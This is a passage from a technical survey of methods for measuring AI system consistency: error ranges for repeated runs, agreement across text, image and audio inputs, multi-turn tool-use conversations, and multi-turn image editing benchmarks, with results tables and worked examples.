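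Newer data support this reply. Outcome consistency, averaged over tasks, equals $(2\bar{p}-1)^2 + 4s^2$, where $\bar{p}$ is the mean success rate and $s^2$ is the variance of success rates across tasks. Li and colleagues published the standard errors needed to calculate $s^2$ for their 507 tasks, and the results are below.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 0.85 |
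| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 0.51 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeed about equally often, but Astra's failures are much more predictable. Outcome consistency also appears to have improved in some models released since the reliability study. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are far more consistent than the older Claude and GPT models in the table, although the comparison covers only one benchmark.

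### An error range for repeated runs

Testers often report a score with a 95% range that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it. When they run the same task repeatedly, a common mistake is to treat each run as a new task. Testers can learn a lot about the dinner request from twenty attempts at it, but those attempts don't show how the system would handle a wedding photograph.

The remedy is to average the runs of each task first. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these rates and $M$ is the number of tasks, then

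$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \bar{p})^2}{M(M-1)}}$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a simulated example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate is 48%, and the correct standard error is 0.073, which gives a range from 34% to 63%. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025 and a range from 43% to 53%, which is far too narrow.

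The same method works for pass^k if the tester replaces each $p_i$ with that task's pass^k estimate. Li and colleagues instead use the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a random selection of tasks, keep all 20 runs of each task together, and measure how much the score varies between selections.

More runs reduce only part of the error. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates $q$ across tasks, and the tester runs each task $N$ times, then

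$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{average of } q(1-q)}{N}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets does not shrink as $N$ grows. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four runs per task halve the squared error compared with one run, but even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of it. On the same assumption, a tester who can afford 100 runs gets these standard errors:

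| Plan | Standard error of the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 5.0 points |
| 50 tasks, two runs each | 5.8 points |
| 20 tasks, five runs each | 7.6 points |

Running many tasks once each gives the most precise success rate, but it can't measure consistency. A tester who needs both can run many tasks once and repeat a random subset of them.

All these ranges apply to tasks like the ones in the test. If the tester cares only about those exact tasks, as a company with a fixed list of routine requests might, variation between tasks no longer adds to the error. The standard error in Milletarì and Kundu's example then falls to about 0.020, and more runs reduce it further.

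Like repeated runs of one task, several rewordings of one request or several questions about one photograph should count as one group when calculating the standard error. Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

When comparing two systems, the tester should run both on the same tasks and calculate the difference in results on each task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares success counts task by task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can detect an improvement from one success to two even if no task becomes fully reliable.

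A perfect record on a single task is weaker evidence than it looks. The formulas above give a standard error of zero for the success rate, but a system with a true success rate of 55% has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. A system with a true success rate of 86% has about the same chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

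## Consistency when the same content arrives as text, image or sound

A tester can also send the same words in different forms, such as the dinner request as typed text and then as a screenshot of that text. A system with cross-modal consistency gives the same answer to both.

It is hard to make content identical across formats. A photograph of a dinner and a written description of it never contain quite the same information, so a model may be justified in answering differently. Rendering text as an image avoids this problem because the image contains the same words and little else.

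### Ruling out reading errors

If a model misreads "8 guests" as "3 guests" in a screenshot, its answer may change even though it reasons the same way. A sharper image could fix the misreading, but it wouldn't help a model that reads the text correctly and still answers differently.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) separates errors in reading an image from other causes of inconsistency by asking each model to transcribe every image in a separate request. Its main scores include only questions for which the model transcribed every letter and digit correctly.

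Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency on all questions fell from 76.3% with sharp images (200 dots per inch) to 53.6% with coarse ones (50 dots per inch). On the questions it transcribed perfectly, consistency was 76.8% with sharp images and 78.5% with coarse ones, so reading errors explain the whole drop. Transcription is an imperfect check, because a model can read an image correctly in one request and misread it in the next.

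### Three measures of agreement

The benchmark, called REST, uses exam questions (MMLU), school science questions (ARC), mathematical word problems (GSM-Symbolic) and 150 newly written sets of equations. Each question comes as text, as an image, and in a mixed form that is part text and part image. If $a_t$, $a_i$ and $a_m$ are the model's answers to the three forms, $c$ is the number of forms it answers correctly, and $N$ is the number of questions, the three measures are

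$$\text{RER} = \frac{|\{a_t = a_i = a_m\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{CFR} = \frac{|\{1 \le c \le 2\}|}{|\{c \ge 1\}|}, \qquad \text{MMC} = \frac{|\{c \ge 1\}|}{N}$$

Max modal coverage (MMC) is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one form. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) is the share of those solved questions that it fails in another form. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of all questions for which it gives the same answer in every form.

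Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions, and B is always correct.

| Question | Text | Mixed | Image | Same answer | Forms solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | B | B | B | Yes | 3 |
| 6 | C | C | C | Yes | 0 |
| 7 | B | B | D | No | 2 |
| 8 | B | A | A | No | 1 |
| 9 | D | D | B | No | 1 |
| 10 | A | C | D | No | 0 |

The text and image answers agree on six of the ten questions, so RER is 60%. The model solved eight questions in at least one form, so MMC is 80%. It failed three of those eight in another form, so CFR is 37.5%. Its accuracy is 70% with text and 60% with images. This 10-point gap greatly understates the inconsistency, because it equals one question in ten, while the answers differ on four.

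RER counts question 6 as a success even though every answer is wrong, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. MMC, like pass@k, can reward lucky guesses. It gives a model three attempts, and three independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 58% of the time.

### Results for 15 models

RER ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% on correctly transcribed questions. In this selection, RER and CFR are averages over all four sets of questions, and the other columns cover only MMLU.

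| Model | RER | CFR | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | MMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 90.1% | 85.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 84.4% | 77.0% | 89.8% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 47.0% | 31.4% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 29.5% | 25.3% | 68.7% |

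We can learn little about the effect of modality from the lowest scores, because DeepSeek's smallest model was barely better than guessing even with text, and a model that guesses will rarely give the same answer three times. The results near the top are more informative. GPT-5-mini solved nearly all the questions in at least one form, but it failed about one in eleven of those in another form.

Most models did best with text, but there were exceptions. On the new equations, which no model could have memorised, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2% when they were given as text and 75.2% when they were given as images. The small InternVL3-2B did better with images, solving 33.3% compared with 14.0% as text.

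Two features of the set-up probably lower the scores. The researchers turned off or minimised extended reasoning in GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They also ran each form only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Running the text version twice would give an estimate of that variation.

### Resolution, colour and font

REST+ repeats the test with 1,085 MMLU questions, each shown in ten images that vary in font, resolution and colour. InternVL3-14B had the highest RER, at 72.1%. Scores were bound to fall, because up to eleven forms of a question must now agree instead of three.

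Higher resolution helped some models even when they had read the text correctly. GPT-5-mini's RER rose from 75.1% at 50 dots per inch to 84.0% at 200, while Gemma-3-12B's fell from 73.0% to 65.7%.

Van Sprang and colleagues provide only weak evidence that text colour affects accuracy. They conclude that colour matters because every model was more accurate with at least one colour than with black text. But each of the six colours appeared on only about 180 questions, so chance can move a score of 85% by about five points either way, and the best of six colours will often beat black by luck. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 81.9% with black text, 86.8% with red and 80.5% with blue.

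Tests on REST+ showed no clear effect of font, but *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that font could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. The two results are compatible if the handwriting font was much harder to read than the fonts in REST+.

### Transcribing first

One possible remedy is to have the model transcribe the text in the image before solving the problem. In REST, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 10.1 points on the equations but lowered it by 3.5 points on MMLU. GPT-5-mini gained about a point on each set, while GPT-4o-mini lost 5.0 points on MMLU.

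Sun and colleagues had each model transcribe the image, then gave it only its own transcript in a new request. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, InternVL3-8B's accuracy rose from 49.51% to 87.87%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 85.14% to 68.16%. The size of GPT-5.2's drop depends on the prompt, since the model scored 96.51% when the instruction was inside the image instead of typed beside it. Several models scored zero on programming tasks after transcription. The researchers suggest that the transcripts lost the indentation, which can change what a program does.

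### Why the answers differ

One explanation is that models reason less when a question is given as an image. In the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to text and 32 in response to images. The researchers then trained it on its own correct text-based reasoning, paired with images of the questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, even though the training didn't change the part of the model that processes images. That is strong evidence that poor vision was not the main problem for this model. Reduced reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because REST told models to think step by step in every form and still found differences.

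Another explanation concerns how closely a model's internal representations of a picture and its text label match. Van Sprang and colleagues measured how often a picture's representation was closer to that of its own label than to those of 999 others. Models for which this happened more often tended to have a higher RER. This is only a correlation, and a stronger model might do better on both measures for some other reason.

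Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, went further by altering the representations. They gave three models matching questions as audio and as images, and found a pattern in the representations that predicted when the answers would differ. Changing that pattern had no more effect than changing a random one, so a pattern that predicts inconsistency need not cause it. Changing the part that encodes the answer created disagreement in 77% to 100% of cases when the change was made for one modality only, and in 5% to 25% when the same change was made for both. The experiment shows where disagreement can be produced, but not why answers differ in normal use.

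Ordinary pictures add another difficulty, because the model has to recognise what they show. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in 1,516 MMLU questions with computer-generated pictures, such as a picture of a gas tank for "gas tank". All 42 models did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. The average loss was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. For some models, the researchers also replaced the words with images of the written words.

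| Model | Text | Images of the words | Pictures of the things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

The stronger models scored less than a point lower when they had to read words from an image, so the kind of gap that REST measures may have nearly closed for them. They still scored 4 to 8 points lower with pictures of things. Some of that drop may come from the pictures themselves, since two people choosing among four options correctly identified only 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of them.

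Whether a model's gap on one test predicts its gap on another depends on the material. When the researchers also replaced words with pictures in GSM8K problems, the models with large gaps on MMLU had large gaps there too (a correlation of 0.98 across nine models). But across eight models, the MMLU gaps had almost no correlation with those on SEAM, a test that uses chess, chemistry, music and graphs. A company that handles scanned invoices should therefore measure consistency on scanned invoices.

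### Adding sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to sound. Each of its 10,220 items has matching text, visual material and audio, such as the words "dog barking", a picture of a barking dog and a recording of one. The question is in one modality and the four answer options are in another. Each item is tested in all six pairings of question and answer modality, for a total of 61,320 questions.

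| Question → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision → text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text → vision | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Vision → audio | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Audio → vision | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |
| Average | 70.6% | 58.6% | 91.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model tested. Its scores varied by 30 points across the directions, compared with 9 for people, so differences in how hard the material was can explain only part of the spread. It scored 89.3% on general knowledge but only 50.1% on spatial reasoning.

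To measure the effect of a modality, Wang and colleagues swap it for another while keeping the other side of the question fixed. For text and audio, the calculation is

$$(\text{Acc}_{V \to A} - \text{Acc}_{V \to T}) + (\text{Acc}_{A \to V} - \text{Acc}_{T \to V})$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8), or about −49. The figure adds two losses, so replacing text with audio lowers the score by about 24 points on average. Replacing vision with audio lowers it by about 16 points, and replacing text with vision lowers it by about 8.

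Scores also depend on which modality is used for the question and which for the options. Gemini scored 8.8 points higher when it matched a picture to written options than when it matched text to pictures. In one example, it recognised the sound of a didgeridoo when the options were words but chose the wrong picture when they were images.

Giving a model two modalities together doesn't always help. When the question combined sound and vision and the options were text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about a point higher than with vision alone, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5 points lower.

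These averages can't show how often the answer to a particular item changed, because XModBench has no equivalent of RER. Its main scores are also for models from 2025 or earlier. Cho and Park tested newer models, including Gemma-4-E4B, on some of its items, but they studied the causes of disagreement and didn't produce a new ranking. None of the studies of cross-modal consistency described here tested the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

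### Reading an image directly or through a tool

An orchestrator that accepts images can often either read a photograph itself or send it to a captioning tool and work from the description. The results above suggest that this choice can change the answer, but the studies did not test this directly because they fixed the form of the input instead of letting an orchestrator choose it. The closest evidence is the experiment in which GPT-5.2 and InternVL3-8B worked from their own transcripts, which made one model perform worse and the other better.

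A transcript can preserve every word on a page, but a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and the captioner may not know what the user will ask. If the dinner photograph is captioned only "seven people at a table", a model cannot tell from the caption who sat beside the grandmother. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests for this loss by having a text-only model answer about 50 questions per image from the caption alone.

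Good captions can still be useful. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model given captions from the two largest of four captioning models correctly answered over 75% of questions about images. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) cites an earlier study of Brazilian university entrance exams in which GPT-4 often did better with captions than with images.

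A benchmark score can also depend on how the content reaches the model, which the model's name doesn't show. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which could not accept audio, by giving it another model's written description of each recording, so the score reflects the performance of both models.

A tester can measure the effect of the route by sending the same requests through each one. One version of the system receives the photograph, another only the caption, and a third both. *Read Before You Use* (2026) makes a similar comparison for stored images, either replacing them with captions or keeping them and adding captions. The tester should run each version several times. If two runs on the same route agree on 90% of requests and two runs on different routes agree on 75%, the change of route accounts for about 15 percentage points of disagreement. The tester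 must also check which answers are correct, because the route with the most stable answers may repeat the same mistake, such as always leaving out the same person.

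## Consistency across the turns of a conversation

Suppose the user listens to the Spanish recording and says "make it warmer", then listens to the new one and says "use the first version, but shorter". Neither request mentions Spanish, the grandmother or the photograph, so the system has to carry them over from the first turn. The system must keep four kinds of information from one turn to the next.

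| What must persist | In this conversation | A possible slip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts the user stated | The tall man is Uncle Luis | The new message calls him a neighbour |
| Constraints the user set | The message is short and in Spanish | The warmer version is in English |
| What words refer to | "It" is the message, and "the first version" is the message from the first turn | The system makes the colours of the photograph warmer |
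| Parts the user did not ask to change | The names and the family news | The warmer version leaves out the new job |

### Follow-up requests in ToolTurns

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations of three requests each. A simulated user opens each conversation with a deliberately vague request and reveals the missing details if the model asks for them. In one conversation, the user asks when "a big game" is, meaning a Lakers basketball game in October. After each answer, the simulated user writes a follow-up that builds on what the model said, so each model gets different follow-ups.

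The conversations draw on 1,827 tools with 11,004 operations, of which an agent sees 26.5 on average. The tools return stored results or, where none exist, results that a language model makes up. A model judge decides whether each answer fully met the user's need. The table gives the success rates and, in the last column, a separate score for dialogue quality.

| Model | Opening request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Whole dialogues | Quality (0 to 1) |
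| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 36.4 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 33.9 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 29.3 | 0.683 |
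| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 25.1 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 26.0 | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 24.9 | 0.693 |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues. Most of that gap is expected, because all three requests in a dialogue must succeed. If each request succeeded independently 69.6% of the time, all three would succeed in $0.696^3$, or about 34%, of dialogues. The actual rate is a little higher, so successes tend to occur together. Gholami and colleagues suggest this is because some problems are harder, or because an agent that finds the right tool and context early keeps succeeding. The tendency is fairly weak, because Opus could have completed 65.4% of the dialogues if its failures had overlapped as much as possible.

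The drop in scores after the opening request is better evidence that models have trouble with conversation. Every model scored lower on both follow-ups, and the average across models fell from 67.9% to 59.4%. The size of a model's drop is hard to interpret on its own. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points by the second follow-up, but it had the lowest score on the opening request. GPT-OSS lost 16.2 points partly because, in 56.1% of its dialogues, it answered without using the command that marks a request as finished.

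The measured drop may also be too large, because the judge sees only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request. In one dialogue, a tool returned a wallet balance of 2.50 ether, a cryptocurrency, and Gemma 4 reported it correctly. When the user then asked for a breakdown, a second tool returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge could not see where those figures came from and marked them as fabricated. Gemma's answer may still have deserved to fail, since it did not address the conflict between the two tools.

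Gholami and colleagues did not measure how much this affects the scores, but a rough calculation suggests it can't explain the whole drop. Their keyword search found allegations of unsupported content in 16.5% of the judge's explanations for failed follow-ups. Since 40.6% of follow-ups failed on average, these cases make up about 6.7% of all follow-ups. If the judge was wrong about all of them, follow-up success would rise to about 66%, still slightly below the 67.9% for opening requests. The search may have missed other wrong verdicts, though.

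The follow-ups may also simply be harder questions than the opening requests. To check this, a tester could rewrite each follow-up so that it makes sense on its own and ask it in a new conversation. If the agent does better there, the earlier turns are hurting its performance.

### Good conversations that solve nothing

ToolTurns uses a model judge to score quality, based on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. These scores were a poor guide to task success. Their rank correlation with it was 0.23, which is too small to distinguish from no relationship with nine models. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score and the second-lowest success rate.

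In one dialogue, the user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands ended at Lenovo, before reaching Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini reported the problem and gave up on all three requests. It scored 0.925 for quality because it had made few calls and had not contradicted the tool's output. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its training data. The judge passed all three answers, but Claude's quality score was only 0.600.

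The consistency rating is especially easy to misread because it penalises an agent for contradicting facts it took from a tool earlier, but not for getting those facts wrong. An agent that never reuses a fact also gets full marks. When asked about the Lakers, GPT-OSS invented three dates for home games. The simulated user accepted them and asked about the start time of the first game, then about the food there. An agent that kept to those dates would still get full marks for consistency.

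People agreed with the judge more on task success (Cohen's kappa of 0.68) than on quality (0.53), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Success is therefore the better main score, and the quality ratings are more useful for investigating failures. The nine models don't include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so current systems may well do better.

### Scoring an edited picture object by object

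ToolTurns tests answers, but users also ask a system to change the same artifact repeatedly. If the user also wants to send the dinner photograph and asks for a green tablecloth, the system should change the tablecloth without altering the candles. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of check for 572 real images, each edited three times.

1. GPT-4o lists the objects in the image with their colours, materials and any text. An object detector removes the ones it can't find.
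2. The program chooses one of nine types of instruction: add, remove or replace an object; change its colour, material, text, position or number; or change the background. It keeps a list of the original objects that no instruction has touched.
3. After each edit, the detector checks additions, removals, replacements, positions and numbers. A vision model checks the other types, looking at a close-up of the object where there is one.

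The program then calculates two scores and combines them:

$$\text{CC}_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{bg}} + \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{o \in U_t} s_o\right), \qquad O_t = \sqrt{\text{IF}_t \times \text{CC}_t}$$

$\text{CC}_t$ measures preservation after turn $t$ as the mean of $s_{\text{bg}}$, the background's similarity to the original, and $U_t$, the average similarity of the untouched objects. $\text{IF}_t$ is the share of images on which every edit up to turn $t$ succeeded, and $O_t$ is the overall score. The results below are percentages for seven of the 16 editors.

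| Editor | First edit succeeded | All three edits succeeded | Preservation after three edits | Overall after three edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedream 4.0 | 75.93 | 41.59 | 85.86 | 59.76 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.19 | 40.08 | 88.49 | 59.55 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 73.89 | 38.61 | 88.61 | 58.49 |
| FLUX.2-max | 75.55 | 39.36 | 85.78 | 58.10 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.12 | 38.35 | 75.50 | 53.81 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.90 | 22.55 | 77.98 | 41.93 |
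| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 59.97 | 16.61 | 90.22 | 38.71 |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence, since chance can move a success rate of 41.59% on 572 images by about four points either way. Newer editors have also overtaken them.

Success rates fall from the first column to the second for different reasons in different editors. Seedream's success rate on each separate edit stayed at about 76%, so its decline is what we would expect from three independent chances to fail. Qwen-Image-Edit got worse at editing as the conversation went on. It completed all three edits on only 22.55% of images, whereas it would have done so on about 39% if it had kept its first-turn rate.

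Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen had learned to edit real photographs and struggled to edit its own output. A second experiment supports this. When they combined the three instructions into one prompt and applied it to the original image, Qwen's success rate rose to 27.62%. The same change lowered Nano Banana's from 35.35% to 28.14%, so combining the instructions does not help every model.

Qwen's images also became brighter from turn to turn, as did those of several other editors. The researchers measured the brightness below which 99.9% of an image's pixels fall, which reveals overexposed areas without depending on a single stray pixel. In one sequence, white streaks appeared and the score from a model trained on people's preferences fell from 6.19 to 3.34, yet a vision model still rated the image favourably. A tester should therefore measure brightness and colour directly. These measurements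 also help separate a change the user requested, such as a "warmer" photograph, from drift that would have happened anyway.

The automatic checks of whether an edit succeeded matched people's judgments 81.3% of the time, close to the 85.5% agreement between people. A vision model alone matched people's judgments 75.2% of the time. The main weakness of the checks is the detector. In one image, it identified a new wooden fence as both the fence and the stone railing it had replaced, so the checks marked a correct edit as a failure.

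### Why change and preservation both need a score

An editor can most easily preserve an image by leaving it unchanged, but redrawing everything is the easiest way to make a requested change. GPT-Image-1 completed about as many edits as Nano Banana 2 but preserved much less of the original. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev had the best preservation score of the 16 editors but completed few edits.

EdiVal-Agent discourages both extremes by using the square root of the product of the two scores as the overall score. An editor that always returned the original image would get 0% for the edits and 100% for preservation, and so 0% overall. An ordinary average would give it 50%, more than the 44% it would give UltraEdit, one of the weaker editors, after three turns.

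The overall score combines the average edit score with the average preservation score, so it doesn't show whether the same image did well on both. Imagine an editor that makes every requested change on half the images but ruins the rest of each one, and returns the other half of the images unchanged. If preservation is 50% on the ruined images and 100% on the unchanged ones, the editor scores 50% for edits, 75% for preservation and 61% overall. It would rank first in the table, though none of its images would be usable. A tester should also count the images on which the change succeeded and the rest stayed acceptably close to the original.

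Edits sometimes change more than they need to. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compared settings for three methods of editing medical images of the retina. For two of them, taking the patient's identity into account when choosing a setting led to weaker editing, which preserved the eye's identity better and barely affected how often the edit succeeded. At the setting that most favored editing, readers judged one method's results to show a different eye more often than the same eye.

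The choice of reference image matters too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) scores each result against the image from the previous turn. This is right for a request such as "add another candle", because the number of candles should rise by one. It is a weak test of preservation, since a face that changes slightly at every turn can pass each comparison and end up unrecognisable. EdiVal-Agent compares each result with the original image, which catches gradual drift but doesn't show which turn caused it, so it is best to make both comparisons.

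### Longer chains of edits

Three turns may be too few to reveal drift. *IMAGAgent* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested editors over five turns and measured image similarity (higher is better).

| Editor | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniGen | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.480 |
| UltraEdit | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.698 |

OmniGen led after one turn and was slightly behind after three, but two more turns left it far behind.

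*MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of eight image edits. A model judge gives each result two scores from 0 to 10, one for following the instruction and one for preserving the rest of the image. If either score falls below 6, both become zero for all later turns, because later edits build on a faulty image. Some results for the first four turns follow.

| Editor | Instruction, turn 1 | Instruction, turn 4 | Preservation, turn 1 | Preservation, turn 4 |
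| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 9.53 | 9.79 | 9.06 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 | 9.31 | 9.58 | 8.53 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 | 9.34 | 9.60 | 7.69 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 8.62 | 8.72 | 7.82 |
| OmniGen2 | 6.75 | 1.52 | 7.46 | 1.24 |

The first four editors still followed instructions well at turn four, but their preservation scores had fallen more. A test that scored only how well the editors followed the latest instruction would have missed most of Seedream's decline.

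Under the zero rule, a system gets no credit for any turn after a failure. This makes sense for a fixed series of edits, because a good fourth edit is of little use if the second one removed the user's grandmother from the picture. The rule is too strict for a conversation in which the user can object. If the user says "put Grandma back" and the system does so, the system still scores zero on the remaining turns. Testers who allow corrections should score recovery separately.

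One clean test of drift is to ask an image editor to change nothing. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren et al., 2026) shows a sequence of five edits, each followed by two instructions to "keep the image as is". Any change after those instructions is an error. In the outputs of the original FLUX.2 Klein, an animal's fur gradually lost its texture and the colours shifted strongly. Training the model on its own earlier outputs made it more stable. Testers still need to include real edits, because an editor that ignores every instruction would pass the no-change steps.

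### Whether people still look like themselves

A person's face can slowly change across turns while the rest of the picture stays consistent. EdiVal-Agent doesn't test this directly, because its object lists include people's clothing but not their identity. In a photograph meant for a grandmother, keeping the people recognizable probably matters more than keeping the tablecloth the same.

*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) used a face-recognition model to compare each edited face with the average of several photographs of the same person. Identical faces would score 1. The edits included turning the head, changing the lighting and adding sunglasses.

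| Editor | Start | After four edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| GPT-Image-2 with Phota Identity | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Nano Banana 2 with Phota Identity | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Some of the drop may come from the requested changes, since a turned head or sunglasses can make a face harder to match. But the drop was 0.18 for GPT-Image-2 alone and only 0.09 with Phota Identity, which stores a profile of each person, so the same edits can be made with a smaller drop. These results need independent confirmation because the researchers work for Phota Labs, which makes Phota Identity.

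Group photographs are harder. Across the benchmark, GPT-Image-2's similarity fell from about 0.71 for large faces to 0.56 for faces shorter than a tenth of the image's height, and seven people around a table could easily have faces that small. Similarity also fell as the number of people increased, so a tester should score every face separately.

A face-recognition score is an imperfect measure of likeness. Strangers can compare a face with a reference photograph, but they may miss details that a relative would notice. Ren and colleagues therefore also collected about 1,000 comparisons from the people pictured and others who knew them personally. These raters preferred the versions with Phota Identity, though they were judging the whole image, not just the likeness.

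### Finding the version the user means

Many image editors take only the previous image and the new instruction as input, so they cannot follow "use the first version" after several edits. MTEdit, by Chen and colleagues, therefore includes three sets of tasks that require information from earlier turns. In the first, a constraint from an early instruction must hold in later turns. In the second, an instruction refers to an earlier object with a pronoun or a description. In the third, the user gives a full instruction and then adjusts it with short ones such as "make it warmer".

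An editor that remembers only some of the earlier images may not be able to return to the one a user asks for. *AnchorEdit* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that always keeps the original image in memory, along with a limited number of recent versions. This helps it preserve a person's appearance over ten or more edits. But a user who asks for "the first version" usually means the first edited result rather than the original photograph, and after enough turns that result is no longer in memory.

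The orchestration layer can solve this by saving every result as a separate file and recording the turn that produced it. When the user asks for an earlier version, the orchestrator passes that version's file to the tool. IMAGAgent also keeps a history of its plans, results and feedback. It treats accepted edits as constraints on later ones, which could stop a new background from undoing an earlier change to a hat. But a user who returns to the first version wants some of those changes undone, so the system also has to determine when to drop a constraint.

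### What to check after each turn

For the dinner conversation, a tester can write down in advance what should change at each turn and what should not.

| Turn | What should change | What should stay the same | What to look for in the trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Turn this into a short message…" | A message and a recording now exist | The photograph | The system saves the text and recording as the first version |
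| "Make it warmer" | The wording is more affectionate, and there is a new recording | Spanish, the grandmother, the sender, the names and the news | The input is the first message, and the new files don't overwrite the old ones |
| "Use the first version, but shorter" | The message has fewer words than the first version | Spanish, the grandmother, the sender and the tone of the first version | The input is the first version, not the warmer one |

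A system can easily get the last request wrong by shortening the wrong message. If the first message has 30 words and the warmer one has 50, a 40-word message is shorter than the one the user just heard but longer than the one they asked to shorten. The tester should also transcribe each recording and compare it with the text, because a system can revise the message but still send the old audio.

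Before the test, the tester needs to decide how to score some ambiguous requests. "Warmer" could refer to the voice as well as the words, so the tester may accept either reading or a question about which one the user means. If the user adds "and don't mention the new job" at the second turn, going back to the first version would bring back the mention of the job. Most people would probably expect the reply to still leave the job out, but the tester should write that into the hidden goal before seeing the system's reply.

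After each turn, the tester can separately mark whether the system made the requested change and whether it kept everything else that should have stayed the same. The turn passes only if the system did both. Reporting the pass rate for each turn is useful alongside the share of conversations with no failure so far, because that share will fall as the conversation goes on even if the system handles every turn equally well.

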